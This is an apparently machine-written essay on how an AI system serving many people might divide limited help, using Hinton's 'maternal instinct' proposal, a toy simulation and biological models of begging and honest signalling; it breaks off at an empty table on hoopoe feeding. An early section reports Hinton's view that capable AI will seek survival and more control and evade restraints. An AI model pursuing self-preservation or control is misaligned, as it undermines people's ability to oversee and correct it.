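# How a caring AI should divide its attention among many people who depend on it

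## The problem of one caring system, many people and limited attention

An AI system that helps people will usually serve many of them, and their requests can add up to more than it can do. Even if developers manage to make it care about them all, it still has to decide how much help each person gets and whose wishes take priority when they conflict. Parents of several children and nurses on busy wards face versions of this problem. Biologists, physicians, philosophers and economists have studied it, mostly without AI in mind.

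Here, a *carer* is whoever gives help and decides how to share it, whether a parent, a clinician or an AI system. A *dependent* is a person who relies on that help and competes with others for it. *Attention* is any limited help the carer can give, such as working time, computing, a follow-up call or a place in a queue. The question is how a carer should divide attention among dependents, and in particular whether the dependent who presses hardest will get most of it.

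### Hinton's proposal and the replies to it

In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton brought wide public attention to the idea that AI should care for people as a parent does. Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, was speaking at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. According to Egan, in *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive*, Hinton expects attempts to keep AI "submissive" to fail because systems much smarter than people will find ways around any restraint. He also expects capable systems to quickly pick up two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. The only case he could name of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was "a mother being controlled by her baby", so he argued that developers should build "maternal instincts" into their models. He conceded that how to do this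 technically was not clear.

Las Vegas Review-Journal's *'They're going to be much smarter than us'* quoted a short form of the proposal: "We need AI mothers rather than AI assistants." *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles* (Boran, 2026) recounted Hinton's reason for preferring mothers, which is that people can fire an assistant but not their mother. That raises the stakes of dividing help badly, because a neglected child mostly cannot go elsewhere as a neglected customer can.

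Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, more or less agreed with Hinton. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are* quoted LeCun calling the proposal "a simplified version of what I've been saying for several years". LeCun's version, "objective-driven AI", hardwires a system so that it can act only to complete objectives people give it, within guardrails. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* listed some of these guardrails, including subservience to humans, empathy, and many low-level rules such as not running people over. LeCun compared them to the parental drives that evolution has hardwired into animals. Rules against injuring people are easy to extend to a crowd, because a robot can follow them toward everyone at the same time. Subservience is harder to extend, because two people can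 give opposite orders, and empathy with both does not determine which one to obey.

The philosopher Paul Thagard objected that human maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. Boran, who endorses this critique, concludes that machines can at best simulate caring, and that a simulation guarantees nothing once incentives change. This is a serious objection to relying on maternal feeling for safety, but it matters much less for allocation, because a system that only behaves as if it cared still gives hours of work to some people and withholds them from others. If anything, Thagard's point is a reason to divide help in a way outsiders can inspect, so that nobody has to trust the system's feelings.

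Others objected to comparing AI to a mother with an infant. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and the chief executive of World Labs, told CNN that it was the wrong framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Harrison Dupré, in *The "Godfather of AI" Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, argued that the "maternal instinct" is doubtful science even for mothers, whose bond with an infant often develops over time. The word "carer" avoids that dispute, since sharing help among people doesn't depend on the carer being a mother. Li's objection matters more here because adults, unlike infants, can explain what they want and why, and can also misstate it on purpose.

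EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026) reported that Hinton again compared people to a dependent child in a talk at the Starmus festival in Tenerife on October 20, 2026. He also asked whether a system that can rewrite its own code could stay protective.

### Why one baby is the easy case

Hinton's proposal concerns how a mother with one baby weighs the baby's interests against her own, so it does not cover choices between children. Even if engineers built a system that put people's welfare far above its own goals, they would still have to decide how it should balance the conflicting needs of several people. Devotion to each person would not be enough to settle this.

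Two years before Hinton's speech, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik had proposed human caregiving as a model for AI alignment. In most theories of cooperation, independent parties trade off their interests against each other. Gopnik wrote in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas* that a carer instead extends her own interests to include those of the person she cares for. This removes much of the need for bargaining when she has one dependent. But if two dependents want the same hour, she has taken on both their interests, so her own aims conflict and she again has to make a trade-off.

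Hinton's analogy has a second weakness when there are several babies. Hinton values the analogy because the weaker party controls the stronger one, but a baby exercises that control largely by crying, so the baby that cries most may get the most control. Similarly, the mechanism meant to keep a powerful AI responsive to people could make it most responsive to the most insistent people.

Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, encountered this problem in a small simulation. A neural network serves people who occasionally become thirsty and ask for water. It has two time steps to serve each request, which it could instead use for a task of its own that earns reward. A learned measure scores each available action by the least harm the network can still guarantee afterwards: 1 if all harm can still be avoided, 0.2 if a request will expire unserved, and 0 if someone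 gets poisoned water. The network may take only actions that score at least 0.5 or, if there are none, those with the highest score. The same 27 learned values cover every situation, whether two people are present or a hundred.

The old values stop working when two people ask at the same time. With two requests open and two steps left, the network must start serving at once, because one step is not enough to serve both people. The old values still rate spending a step on its own work as harmless, because it was harmless with a single request. Balogh counted 8 such wrongly permitted choices in a world of two people and 96 in a world of four. Limiting the water had a similar effect. When only one dose is left, giving it to someone who did not ask leaves nothing for the person who did, and the old values do not account for this. The errors came from simultaneous requests and a finite stock,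 not from the number of people present.

Balogh showed that classifying situations more finely, with 31 or 32 types instead of 27 for the two-request world, recovers the lost distinctions. That would not help when two requests are open and only one step is left, so that one person must go without. Balogh's scoring marks the outcome as a lapse if *any* request expires, so serving one person and serving nobody both score 0.2. The rule permits either, and the network's own reward decides between them. This is a toy world whose designer specified the harms by hand, and the counts are weak evidence about deployed systems. But the gap is general, because a rule for keeping everyone from harm gives no guidance on whom to help when that is impossible.

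### Whether an AI system's attention is scarce

An obvious reply is that software, unlike a mother, can be in two rooms at once. Fortune (2025) quotes Hinton referring to AIs in the plural: "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies." If every person can have their own AI mother, nobody needs to ration attention.

This reply is right for much ordinary help. When someone asks for a translation or an explanation of a tax form, another copy of the system can answer the next person without making the first answer worse. Copying also removes the limits of having one body and one mind, such as fatigue or the need to leave one patient's bedside to reach another's. Where computing is plentiful and the help uses up nothing else that others want, the system should help everyone, and a rule that makes people compete would be a mistake. The test is whether serving one more person leaves less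 for somebody else, as it often does for four kinds of help.

Computing is the most obvious of them. Copying a model's files costs little, but each running copy needs processors and electricity, and providers ration both. Saini (2026), in *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans*, reported that the AI company Anthropic would raise the weekly limits on its programming agent by 25 percent from September 14. The limits apply to its Pro, Max, Team and Enterprise plans, so even business customers' usage remains capped. The size of customers' shares has already been disputed in court. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*, described a lawsuit over the company's offer of "5x or 20x more usage" on one subscription, in which a US judge let key claims proceed and dismissed others. Selling usage in multiples is an *allocation rule*, meaning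 a procedure that turns what the carer knows or is told into shares of help, and this rule bases the shares on what people pay.

Cheaper computing may already have ended this kind of scarcity for short questions, but it is less clear that it will do so for long tasks. An agent that can usefully spend a day on one person's problem can use far more computing per person than a chatbot that answers in seconds, so demand may grow along with supply.

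Human follow-up is harder to multiply than AI conversations. Thousands of copies of an AI can talk with thousands of people in distress, but if a hundred of those people need a visit from a social worker that evening and the town has three social workers, somebody has to decide whom they visit first. Adding copies may make the shortage worse by finding more people who need a visit. In *AI companies are adopting 'care language'*, Green, Macaskill and Steffeney raise a related fear that institutions may treat AI as a cure-all and give caregivers fewer resources, although technology alone cannot fully meet caregivers' complex support needs.

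Some goods are scarce because people share them. A family has one car and one budget, and a manager has one free slot on Thursday afternoon. If each of ten employees gets a personal copy of the assistant, there is still only one slot. A single assistant would have had to choose among the employees, but ten assistants each argue for their own client, so some other procedure must choose. If that procedure is "first to book" or "most persistent", the copies will simply compete with each other at high speed.

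Finally, people's interests can conflict outright. An assistant may have two *principals*, people on whose behalf it acts and whose instructions it takes, such as separated parents who each want the children for the same holiday. More computing can't give both parents what they want, though it might turn up a compromise neither had considered. If no compromise exists, the system has to favour one parent, split the holiday or decline to decide.

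### Need, benefit, demand and claim

A carer with one baby can manage with a single rough idea of what the baby "needs", but a carer with several dependents has to distinguish four things that people tend to confuse when they use that word.

*Need* is how badly off a person is, or will be, without help. A man whose heating fails in January is in great need even if he tells nobody.

*Benefit* is how much a given amount of help would improve a person's situation. A student who has misread one formula may go from failing an exam to passing it after ten minutes of explanation. She needs help much less than the man in the cold house does, but if the assistant can do nothing about his boiler, spending those ten minutes on her does more good. The ethics of triage, the sorting of people by priority when not all can get help at once, is largely about such conflicts between need and benefit.

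*Demand* is what a person asks for and how insistently. A customer who sends eleven messages overnight about a small refund shows high demand and, as far as anyone can tell, low need. The man with the broken boiler shows the reverse. Demand is what a carer observes most directly, and biologists have studied whether it is good evidence of need in the begging of young birds. Even an honest request can differ from what would help the person. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) takes up the writer Brian Christian's point that carers often act against what a person immediately wants for the sake of that person's overall good. An assistant allowed to do this can correct for people who ask for too little, but it can also override people who know their own situation better than it does.

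A *claim* is a moral reason, owed to a particular person, for giving that person help. Suppose an assistant has promised to check Maria's job application by Friday, and on Friday a stranger asks for help with a more urgent one. The stranger may have the greater need, but Maria has a claim that the stranger lacks, and dropping her application would wrong her in particular. Caring does not guarantee that a system will respect such claims. Rousse observes that caring is morally neutral, since drug cartels care about their operations too, and holds that *ethical* care must keep what matters to one person or group answerable to the claims of others. By that standard, a system wholly devoted to one dependent could care a great deal and still treat the rest unfairly.

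### A running example

The following example uses numbers to distinguish these quantities. An assistant has 12 hours of help to divide among four people. Each person has a current level of wellbeing, measured in points on a common scale, and gains a fixed number of points per hour of help, up to the maximum number of hours that person can use.

| Person | Wellbeing now | Gain per hour | Hours the person can use | Hours the person asks for |
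|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Ben | 50 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Chloe | 40 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Dev | 70 | 1 | 12 | 12, insistently |

Ana has the greatest need, and Ben benefits most from each hour. Dev has the highest demand but is the best off and gains the least per hour. Chloe asks for a quarter of what she could use. Nobody in the table has a special claim, such as a promise from the assistant. Together the four ask for 23 hours and could use 32, so the 12 available hours cannot cover either total.

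The numbers are greatly simplified. In practice, the first hour of help usually does more good than the tenth, and no instrument measures Ana's and Dev's wellbeing on the same scale. A real assistant would also see only the last column of the table and have to guess the others, partly from what the four people told it.

Suppose the assistant responds only to insistence and gives Dev all 12 hours. Dev rises from 70 to 82, while Ana stays at 20, Chloe at 40 and Ben at 50. The 12 hours produce a total gain of 12 points.

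## Why a request for help may or may not show need

An assistant that gives Dev all 12 hours is treating his insistence as evidence that he needs them. Insistence is evidence of need only if people in need press harder than people who are comfortable. Insistence would then be an *honest signal*, meaning a display or message that varies reliably with the sender's true need or condition. Biologists have worked on this problem since the 1970s, mostly to explain why nestlings beg their parents for food. They use "honest" in a statistical sense that implies nothing about intentions, and by "a chick wants more food" they mean that natural selection favours chicks that get more food.

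### Parent-offspring conflict

In 1974 the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers explained why a parent and its young should disagree about food. His argument relies on *inclusive fitness*, which is an animal's own reproductive success plus that of its relatives, weighted by how closely related they are. Relatedness is 1/2 between a parent and its offspring and between full siblings, and 1/4 between half-siblings.

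Suppose an extra feed benefits one chick by *B* and harms its siblings, including those not yet hatched, by a total of *C*. The mother is equally related to all of them, so she gains as long as *B* exceeds *C* and should stop once the two are equal. The chick counts itself in full and its full siblings at half, so it wants more until *C* reaches 2*B* (4*B* with half-siblings). When *C* lies between *B* and 2*B*, mother and chick are in conflict. For example, if a feed raises the chick's chance of survival by 10 percentage points and lowers its siblings' chances by 15 in total, the mother loses by giving it, but the chick gains because it counts the 15 as 7.5.

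The same arithmetic applies to the four people sharing the assistant. If an hour goes to Dev instead of Ana, he gains 1 point and she loses 2. If Dev counted Ana's points at half the value of his own, the weight that natural selection favors for a full sister, he would be indifferent about taking the hour. He would not want Ben's hours, because Ben loses 5 points for each one, unless he counted Ben's points at less than a fifth of his own. More generally, an asker who gives other people's losses a weight *w* (where 1 means as much as his own) wants help until they lose 1/*w* times what he gains. So a mild preference for oneself is enough to make someone ask for somewhat too much.

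Requests can still be informative when people have a motive to ask for too much, since exaggerating might not benefit the one asking. If parent birds always fed the loudest chick and being loud did a chick no harm, every chick would be loud, and parents would do better to ignore the noise. But parents in many species do respond to begging, so something must keep it at least partly informative.

### The Sir Philip Sidney game

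The biologist John Maynard Smith built the simplest model of this in 1991 and named it after a story about the Elizabethan statesman Philip Sidney. Sidney, wounded after a battle at Zutphen, is supposed to have handed his water to another soldier, saying "Thy necessity is yet greater than mine."

The game has two players, who are relatives with relatedness *r*. The giver holds a resource that only one of them can use. The asker is either needy or healthy, and only the asker knows which. Having the resource raises a needy asker's chance of survival by *a* and a healthy asker's by a smaller amount, *b*. Handing it over lowers the giver's chance of survival by *d*. Asking lowers the asker's chance by *c*, whether or not the giver responds.

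A giver who hands over the resource loses *d* and gains *r* times whatever the asker gains. Helping the needy therefore pays, and helping the healthy does not, if

*ra* > *d* > *rb*.

An asker who gets the resource gains *a* or *b*, pays *c*, and also suffers *r* times the giver's loss. Asking pays for the needy and not for the healthy if

*a* > *c* + *rd* > *b*.

Bergstrom and Lachmann (1997) derived the same two conditions in *Signalling among relatives. I. Is costly signalling too costly?* They wrote relatedness as *k* and divided both sides of the giver's condition by *k*.

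If *a* = 0.8, *b* = 0.2, *d* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.5, the giver wants to help only the needy, since 0.4 > 0.3 > 0.1. The asker's condition becomes 0.8 > *c* + 0.15 > 0.2, so *c* must be between 0.05 and 0.65. A healthy asker gains by pretending to be needy if *c* is below 0.05, including when it is zero. Above 0.65, even a needy asker does better to stay silent.

If *b* is lowered to 0.1 and everything else stays the same, a healthy asker who lies gains 0.1 and loses 0.15 through the harm to a relative, so lying leaves the asker worse off even when asking carries no penalty. Maynard Smith recalled in an interview that he had not thought of this possibility until he worked through the model. If the asker wants the water only when the giver would want to hand it over, the two do not disagree about the decision, and no penalty is needed to keep the asker honest.

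The smallest loss that asking must impose to keep requests honest is *b* − *rd*, a healthy asker's net gain from lying. Bergstrom and Lachmann pointed out that this minimum does not depend on how common need is. Asking must therefore be as burdensome when nearly all of a carer's dependents are in trouble as when most would be faking, although the information is worth much less in the first case.

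This can leave both the giver and the asker worse off with honest requests than with none. Suppose nine askers in ten are needy and a request takes the minimum of 0.05 from the asker. Requests let the giver keep the resource in the one case in ten when the asker is healthy. That saves the giver 0.3, minus half of the healthy asker's loss of 0.2, for a net gain of 0.2. Averaged over all cases, the gain is 0.02. But nine askers in ten lose 0.05 by making the request, and the giver, who counts their loss at half, loses 0.0225 on average. The asker also does worse than if the giver had handed over the resource unasked. With these numbers, the giver does better without requests when need is more common than eight in nine.

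Bergstrom and Lachmann found a stronger result in a version of the game where both players' conditions vary continuously and every condition is equally likely. In this version, honest but burdensome requests leave both sides worse off than guesswork whenever relatedness is below about 0.816, a range that includes both parents and their young, and full siblings. Similarly, if almost everyone who applies to a hardship fund qualifies, a long form may burden the applicants more than it saves. *Maynard Smith revisited* compares giving without being asked to the unprompted help some primates give when they look after others' young.

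### What happens when asking is too cheap

If making a request lowers the asker's payoff, but by less than the 0.05 that full honesty requires, requests can still convey some information about need. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) studies a *hybrid equilibrium*, in which healthy askers sometimes lie and givers sometimes respond to requests. Given how the other side behaves, neither side can gain by changing.

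Using the numbers above, with *b* again at 0.2, suppose that half of the askers are needy and that asking takes 0.02 from the asker. A healthy asker who lies successfully gains 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05 before subtracting that 0.02, so lying breaks even when the giver responds to 40 percent of requests. The giver breaks even on responding when two-thirds of requests come from the needy, which happens when half of the healthy askers lie. At these rates, every needy asker asks, and 60 percent of them get nothing.

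| Cost of asking | Who asks | What the giver does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Requests carry no usable information | Keeps the resource |
| 0.02 | All the needy and half of the healthy | Helps 40 percent of those who ask |
| 0.05 to 0.65 | Only the needy | Helps everyone who asks |
| Above 0.65 | Nobody | Keeps the resource |

The table shows the most informative stable outcome in each case, but outcomes with no communication are also stable. As asking becomes less of a burden, givers have to ignore more requests to keep liars from benefiting, and when asking is no burden they ignore them all. The needy lose a great deal from this, without any average gain for the liars.

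Kane and Zollman also simulated evolution in a thousand randomly chosen versions of the game, starting each from a thousand random populations. Fully honest, costly signalling was rather unlikely to evolve even where it would have been stable. The hybrid outcome evolved much more often in games where signals cost too little to sustain full honesty. When askers had both a low-cost and a high-cost signal, partial honesty was also far more likely to evolve. The simulations assume that successful strategies spread through reproduction, so the frequencies may not carry over to people. Still, the results suggest that a carer should expect requests to be somewhat informative, rather than assume they must be either perfectly honest or pure noise.

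### Godfray's models of begging

Need and begging both usually vary by degree, and Godfray (1991) modelled them as continuous in *Signalling of need by offspring to their parents*. In the model, a chick knows its own condition but its parent does not, and food helps a chick more when it is in poor condition. Begging harder harms a chick more, at the same rate for every chick. At the honest equilibrium, each level of hunger produces a different level of begging, so the parent can infer how hungry a chick is from how hard it begs.

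Trivers's argument shows how much fitness a chick must lose by begging for its begging to stay honest. Suppose each extra gram of food for a chick lowers its full siblings' combined fitness by 1 unit. The parent stops feeding when another gram would raise the chick's fitness by exactly 1 unit. The chick gives its siblings' loss only half weight, so it would still gain 0.5 units from another gram. To stop it from exaggerating, the extra begging that secures one more gram must lower its fitness by 0.5 units. If the best-fed chick doesn't beg at all and the hungriest gets 4 grams more, the hungriest has to lose 2 units by begging. The economists Nöldeke and Samuelson derived the general form of this result from Godfray's model. As *One problem, too many solutions* states it, the fitness a chick loses by honest begging is proportional to the parent's loss. A human carer should find this troubling,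 because the dependents in the worst condition have to lose the most to be believed.

In the 1991 model, the young compete for food with the parent's future offspring. Godfray (1995), in *Signaling of Need between Parents and Young*, instead modeled two young in the same nest competing for a fixed amount of food, which is closer to four people competing for shares of 12 hours. He showed that an honest equilibrium can still exist, provided that soliciting reduces the fitness of the young that does it. In that equilibrium, needier young solicit more, and selection works against any that misrepresent their condition. He traced the need for this penalty directly to the conflict over shares. An extension covers the case where one chick's begging also harms its nestmate, as when the noise draws a predator.

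In theory, rivalry can help sustain honesty. *Role of begging and sibling competition* (Rodríguez-Gironés, 2001) reports that the 1991 equilibrium was unstable in computer simulations, and that adding direct competition between siblings made it stable again.

Godfray's "need" is closer to benefit than to need as defined in the first section. Bebbington and Kingma (2017) say more exactly, in *No evidence that kin selection increases the honesty of begging signals*, that honest begging should reflect how much fitness a chick would gain per unit of extra investment. Need and benefit go together in a nest if the hungriest chick also gains most from the next worm, as the models assume, but they don't in the running example. If the four people begged like Godfray's chicks, Ben, who gains 5 points an hour, would be loudest, and Ana, who is worst off, would be quieter than both Ben and Chloe. An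 assistant could receive perfectly honest signals of this type and still not know who is worst off.

### Scrambles and signals of quality

In Godfray's models, the parent decides who eats. In a *scramble*, the parent passively feeds whichever chick makes the most conspicuous display, and the chicks settle the shares between themselves. Each chick's share then depends on its strength as well as its hunger.

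Suppose two sibling chicks get food in proportion to how hard they beg, and ignore the effects of their being related. One is hungrier, and food is worth twice as much to it. If begging is equally taxing for both, the hungrier chick begs twice as hard and gets two-thirds of the food. But if it is also weak, so that each unit of effort is three times as taxing for it, it begs only two-thirds as hard as its sibling and gets 40 percent.

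When the chicks are equally strong, a scramble looks like honest signalling, because the hungrier chick begs more and eats more. *Begging for control* (Royle, Parker and Hartley, 2002) argues that many field results offered in support of honest begging fit equally well with models in which the offspring control the food. The difference matters to a carer because a support queue that moves people up each time they write is a scramble, even if its designers think it detects urgency. People with free time, or with software that writes their messages, will reach the front.

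A loud display could also be a sign of strength, which is nearly the opposite of need. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that some signals are reliable because they are handicaps that only strong animals can bear, and Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, modelled the idea formally. *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health* contrasts models of this kind, in which signallers get similar benefits but suffer different amounts of harm, with Godfray's, in which they suffer similar harm but get different benefits. For example, suppose a loud call does 0.2 units of harm to every chick, and food brings 0.5 units of benefit to a hungry chick and 0.1 to a fed one. Only hungry chicks call, so a loud call shows need. If food instead brings 0.3 units of benefit to every chick, but a loud call does 0.1 units of harm to a strong chick and 0.5 to a weak one, only strong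 chicks call, so a loud call shows strength.

*The Crying Game (1997)* raises the possibility that young animals beg to advertise their quality, competing with siblings to look like the better investment. Bebbington and Kingma expect this when some of the brood will probably die, because a parent then has reason to favor the strongest. Such a parent would be interpreting the begging correctly if it fed the loud chick and let the quiet one starve.

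A request can reflect both how much someone needs help and how well she would use it. A long, fluent, well-documented application shows that the applicant has time, education and perhaps good software. This can be decent evidence that she would use the help well, which may be what the giver of a research grant wants to know. But it is poor evidence that she is badly off, and might even be evidence that she isn't. So before an assistant gives weight to how well someone makes their case, its designers need some idea of why making a good case would be harder for the people it should turn away.

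### A cost for lying instead of a cost for asking

A penalty for false signals can keep signals honest without making the honest ones wasteful. If the police fine hoax callers, for example, the fine discourages false calls, and people with real emergencies can still call for free. Recent theory has therefore moved away from the common reading of Zahavi's principle, that honest signals have to be wasteful.

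Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, proved a general version. Let *B*(*z*) be what a signaller gains from receiving an amount *z*, and let *ẑ* be the amount the receiver is willing to give to someone in the signaller's true condition. Left alone, the signaller wants more than *ẑ*. To remove the temptation, add a trade-off *T*(*z*) to the gain:

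*T*(*z*) = *D* − *B*′(*ẑ*)(*z* − *ẑ*) − (½*B*″(*ẑ*) + *ε*)(*z* − *ẑ*)² + …

The middle term cancels the marginal gain from asking for slightly more than *ẑ*. The squared term, with a positive *ε*, makes *ẑ* the best amount to ask for, at least among nearby amounts. *D* is what the trade-off adds to the signaller's fitness when it asks honestly, or takes away if *D* is negative. Neither condition for stability includes *D*, so it can be negative, zero or positive. If it is positive, signalling is worth doing for its own sake, as it might be for someone who finds that writing out a problem clearly helps to solve it. Számadó and colleagues showed that *D* can take any value in both Grafen's and Godfray's models, which biologists cite most often for the view that honesty requires a negative *D*.

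*Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, by Lachmann, Szamado and Bergstrom, had earlier constructed honest equilibria without signal costs for the same two models. Such equilibria also fit the observations better. *Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger* (Redondo and Parejo-Pulido, 2026) describes the support for large intrinsic costs of begging as scant, particularly in birds.

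The result shows that infinitely many honest equilibria exist with signals that take little effort to send, but not that any given population will reach one. It also doesn't specify who or what would penalize lying. Designers who assume that requests will be honest because they *could* be have overlooked the need for that penalty.

Vaguer messages are another way to keep requests honest without making askers give anything up. Bergstrom and Lachmann showed in *Signalling Among Relatives. III. Talk is cheap* that, under very general conditions, the Sidney game allows honest signals that askers lose nothing by sending, and that everyone does better with these signals than with the alternatives studied before. One way this can happen is *pooling*, where askers in several conditions send the same message.

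Suppose there are three equally common conditions, in which help is worth 0.8 (desperate), 0.5 (needy) or 0.1 (healthy), with *d* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.5 as before. Asking does the asker no direct harm. A healthy individual would gain 0.1 by lying but lose 0.15 through the harm to the giver, so it stays silent. The other two both ask. The giver can't tell them apart, but their average gain is 0.65, and half of that, 0.325, is more than 0.3, so it is worth helping whoever asks. The message "please help" is therefore honest even though sending it does the asker no direct harm. A more specific message, "I am desperate", would not stay honest, because the giver would prefer to refuse anyone known to be merely needy, so the needy would also call themselves desperate.

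Redondo and Parejo-Pulido's own data fit this better than Godfray's fine-grained scale, since the posture and calls of starling nestlings together removed less than 5 percent of the uncertainty about how long they had gone without food. This suggests that an assistant should ask people whether something can wait until tomorrow rather than ask them to rate its urgency from 1 to 100. The longer scale probably wouldn't be any more precise in practice, and it would reward whoever is most willing to write "100".

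### People writing to an assistant

The players in these models don't have to be kin. Bergstrom and Lachmann noted that they need only share an interest, as two mates do in each other's survival, and *Attention-Seeking Displays* adds that belonging to the same group can be enough. For people, *w*, the weight an asker gives to others' losses, can replace relatedness.

In the nest and on the battlefield, the asker cares about the giver. The game has to change for an assistant, which loses nothing that matters here by working for Dev. The loss *d* falls on whoever would otherwise have had the hour. An impartial assistant should count that person's loss in full, so it should help when the asker's gain exceeds *d*. With the earlier values, it should still help a needy asker (0.8 > 0.3) and refuse a healthy one (0.2 < 0.3).

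Sending the message takes almost no effort, so *c* drops out. A healthy asker is then deterred only by concern for others, worth 0.3*w*, and by whatever he expects to lose if the assistant catches him. Together these must exceed 0.2 to stop him from asking. Concern alone is enough only if *w* is above two-thirds, which means he gives a stranger's loss more than two-thirds the weight of his own. Many people care this much about their children, and some perhaps about close colleagues, but it seems unlikely that many care this much about a software company's other customers.

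Fear of being caught has to deter the remaining false claims, which is also hard to achieve. If the assistant catches and refuses one false claim in ten, an asker with no concern for others will be deterred only if being caught also brings a further penalty worth more than nine times what the lie would have gained. Checking more often is usually better than punishing more harshly, partly because the assistant will misjudge some honest people and punish them too.

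People asking for help also usually can't see who would lose out. A chick can see and hear its nestmates, but someone who asks an assistant for six hours of work sees an empty text box and may reasonably suppose that nobody is waiting. Even a considerate person can't make allowances for people they don't know about. Telling askers what their request would displace ("two people are ahead of you, one of them with no heating") might make requests more honest with very little effort. The effect is uncertain even in birds. Bebbington and Kingma reanalysed 63 species and found no sign that closer relatedness to future siblings makes begging more honest.

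People who ask for help differ from begging animals in several ways, some of which make their need harder for the assistant to judge. One is that people can reason about how to ask. A begging strategy spreads through a bird population over generations, but a person can learn which phrases move a request up the queue and use them the same day. A signal that used to be a reliable sign of need may therefore become unreliable once the assistant starts acting on it.

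Reputation can discourage false requests for help. Someone who lies about needing help can find the assistant harder to convince later, while an honest person loses nothing. Számadó and colleagues describe this kind of trade-off. It depends on the assistant remembering people and on people being unable to return under a new name, so it should work better in a workplace or a clinic than on a free website.

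People who ask for help can also answer questions, which chicks cannot. The man with the broken boiler can send a photograph of it or give the thermostat reading. Questions take time, though, and Dawkins and Guilford (1991) argued in *The corruption of honest signalling* that when full assessment takes a lot of effort and the extra information adds little, receivers do better to settle for less reliable signals that take less effort. In the running example, the assistant could spend 15 minutes questioning each of the four people. That would take an hour, which could have brought at most 5 points if spent on Ben. If the assistant then moves just two hours from Dev to Ben because of the answers, it gains 8 points, so the questions are worth asking. If a request takes only thirty seconds to fulfil, the assistant should help without asking questions.

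Finally, askers in the models know their own condition, but real people often don't. Someone may not realise that a symptom is serious or that a deadline has legal force. Others know what they need and still ask for too little. Under the left-hand side of the honesty condition, *a* > *c* + *wd*, a needy person stays silent if asking is painful enough, or if she thinks that someone else would lose more. Chloe, who asks for one hour and could use four, may believe that the other three would go to Ben, who gains more from each hour than she does. If they would go to Dev instead, she loses 12 points by holding back and he gains only 3. An assistant that took her modest request as a sign of modest need would penalise her for consideration that Dev did not show.

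## How animal parents share food when there is not enough

Even if begging reveals something about need, parents may not act on it. In birds, this depends partly on how much food the parents can find.

### A comparison of 143 species

Caro, Griffin and colleagues (2016) gathered 1,544 correlations from 306 studies of 143 species in *Unpredictable environments lead to the evolution of parental neglect in birds*. Some relate a chick's begging, or the colour and size of its mouth, to its long-term condition (such as its weight, health or rank in the brood). The rest relate the food a chick gets to its begging, its mouth or its body size. They left studies of short-term hunger out of the first group because a chick can be hungry for an hour without being in poor condition.

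On average, parents gave more food to chicks that begged more, with a correlation of about 0.55. They also gave more to larger chicks (about 0.41) and to chicks with brighter mouths (about 0.35). But in 17 of the 61 species with data on begging, parents did not favour the chicks that begged most. That count is rough. Caro and colleagues attributed only about 23 percent of the variation in responses to begging to true differences rather than measurement error, so some of the 17 species may just have had too few broods to reveal a preference. Parents fed smaller chicks more in only 2 of 120 species, which is the more surprising result if parents are supposed to be looking for the neediest chick.

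Caro and colleagues then tested whether food supply explains the variation, using two measures. *Environmental quality* is how good conditions were relative to the norm for that population. For example, owls are in a poor environment when the voles they eat have died off, and pigeons are in a good one when they get extra grain. *Predictability* is whether parents can foresee how many chicks they will be able to feed. The researchers didn't measure this directly but inferred it from whether a species regularly loses its last-hatched chicks, on the theory that parents who cannot foresee the food supply lay as many eggs as they could support if food were plentiful.

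In species that usually raise the whole brood, chicks in worse condition begged more. In species that regularly lose chicks, begging was unrelated to condition, but chicks in better condition had more colourful mouths. The colour comes from pigments that a chick has to get from its food over a long period, so a weak chick can't easily produce it. Across all species, chicks in worse condition were also more likely to beg hard when the environment was good.

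Parents responded more to begging in good environments, and more to body size and mouth colour in poor ones. The preference for large chicks was also much stronger in species that regularly lose chicks (a correlation of about 0.46, against 0.19 in the others), but parents' response to begging did not detectably differ between the two groups. So despite the paper's title, the evidence that parents discount begging in a shortage comes from differences in environmental quality, not predictability.

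Caro and colleagues reran the analysis of size without the studies that measured parental preference by which chicks died or grew, and the difference hardly changed. Including those studies could have made the result circular, because deaths of late-hatched chicks also helped to define the species that lose chicks.

They also raise a more serious caveat themselves, that when food is short, all the chicks may be hungry and beg at similar rates. Begging would then be a poor predictor of which chicks get fed, even if parents were still paying attention to it. Similarly, after an earthquake, every patient in a hospital corridor may be honestly calling for help, and a nurse couldn't use the calls to decide whom to treat first.

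### Tree swallows, hoopoes and boobies

Leonard and Horn (1996), in *Provisioning rules in tree swallows*, found that large and small nestlings begged alike and got food at similar rates, though mothers favoured the small ones and fathers the large ones. Caro and colleagues also describe tree swallow mothers as favouring smaller nestlings, but say that those nestlings beg more. In the 1996 study, both parents responded to nestlings that begged sooner, reached higher and sat nearer the front of the nest box. In the playback experiments of Leonard and Horn (2001), in *Begging calls and parental feeding decisions in tree swallows (Tachycineta bicolor)*, parents preferred the kinds of call that hungrier nestlings make, but did not discriminate between louder and softer calls.

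Hoopoe mothers mostly ignore their smallest chicks. For the first week or so after hatching begins, the mother stays in the nest and hands out the prey that the father brings, so the division is largely up to her. Ferrer-Pereira, Martínez-Renau and colleagues (2023), in *Food supply and provisioning behavior of parents*, filmed hoopoe nests in southeast Spain. In the 43 nests with chicks of all three sizes, they recorded what happened to 2,944 prey items:

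| Size of chick | Share of feeding events at which chicks of this size begged | Share of prey they got |
|---|---|---|
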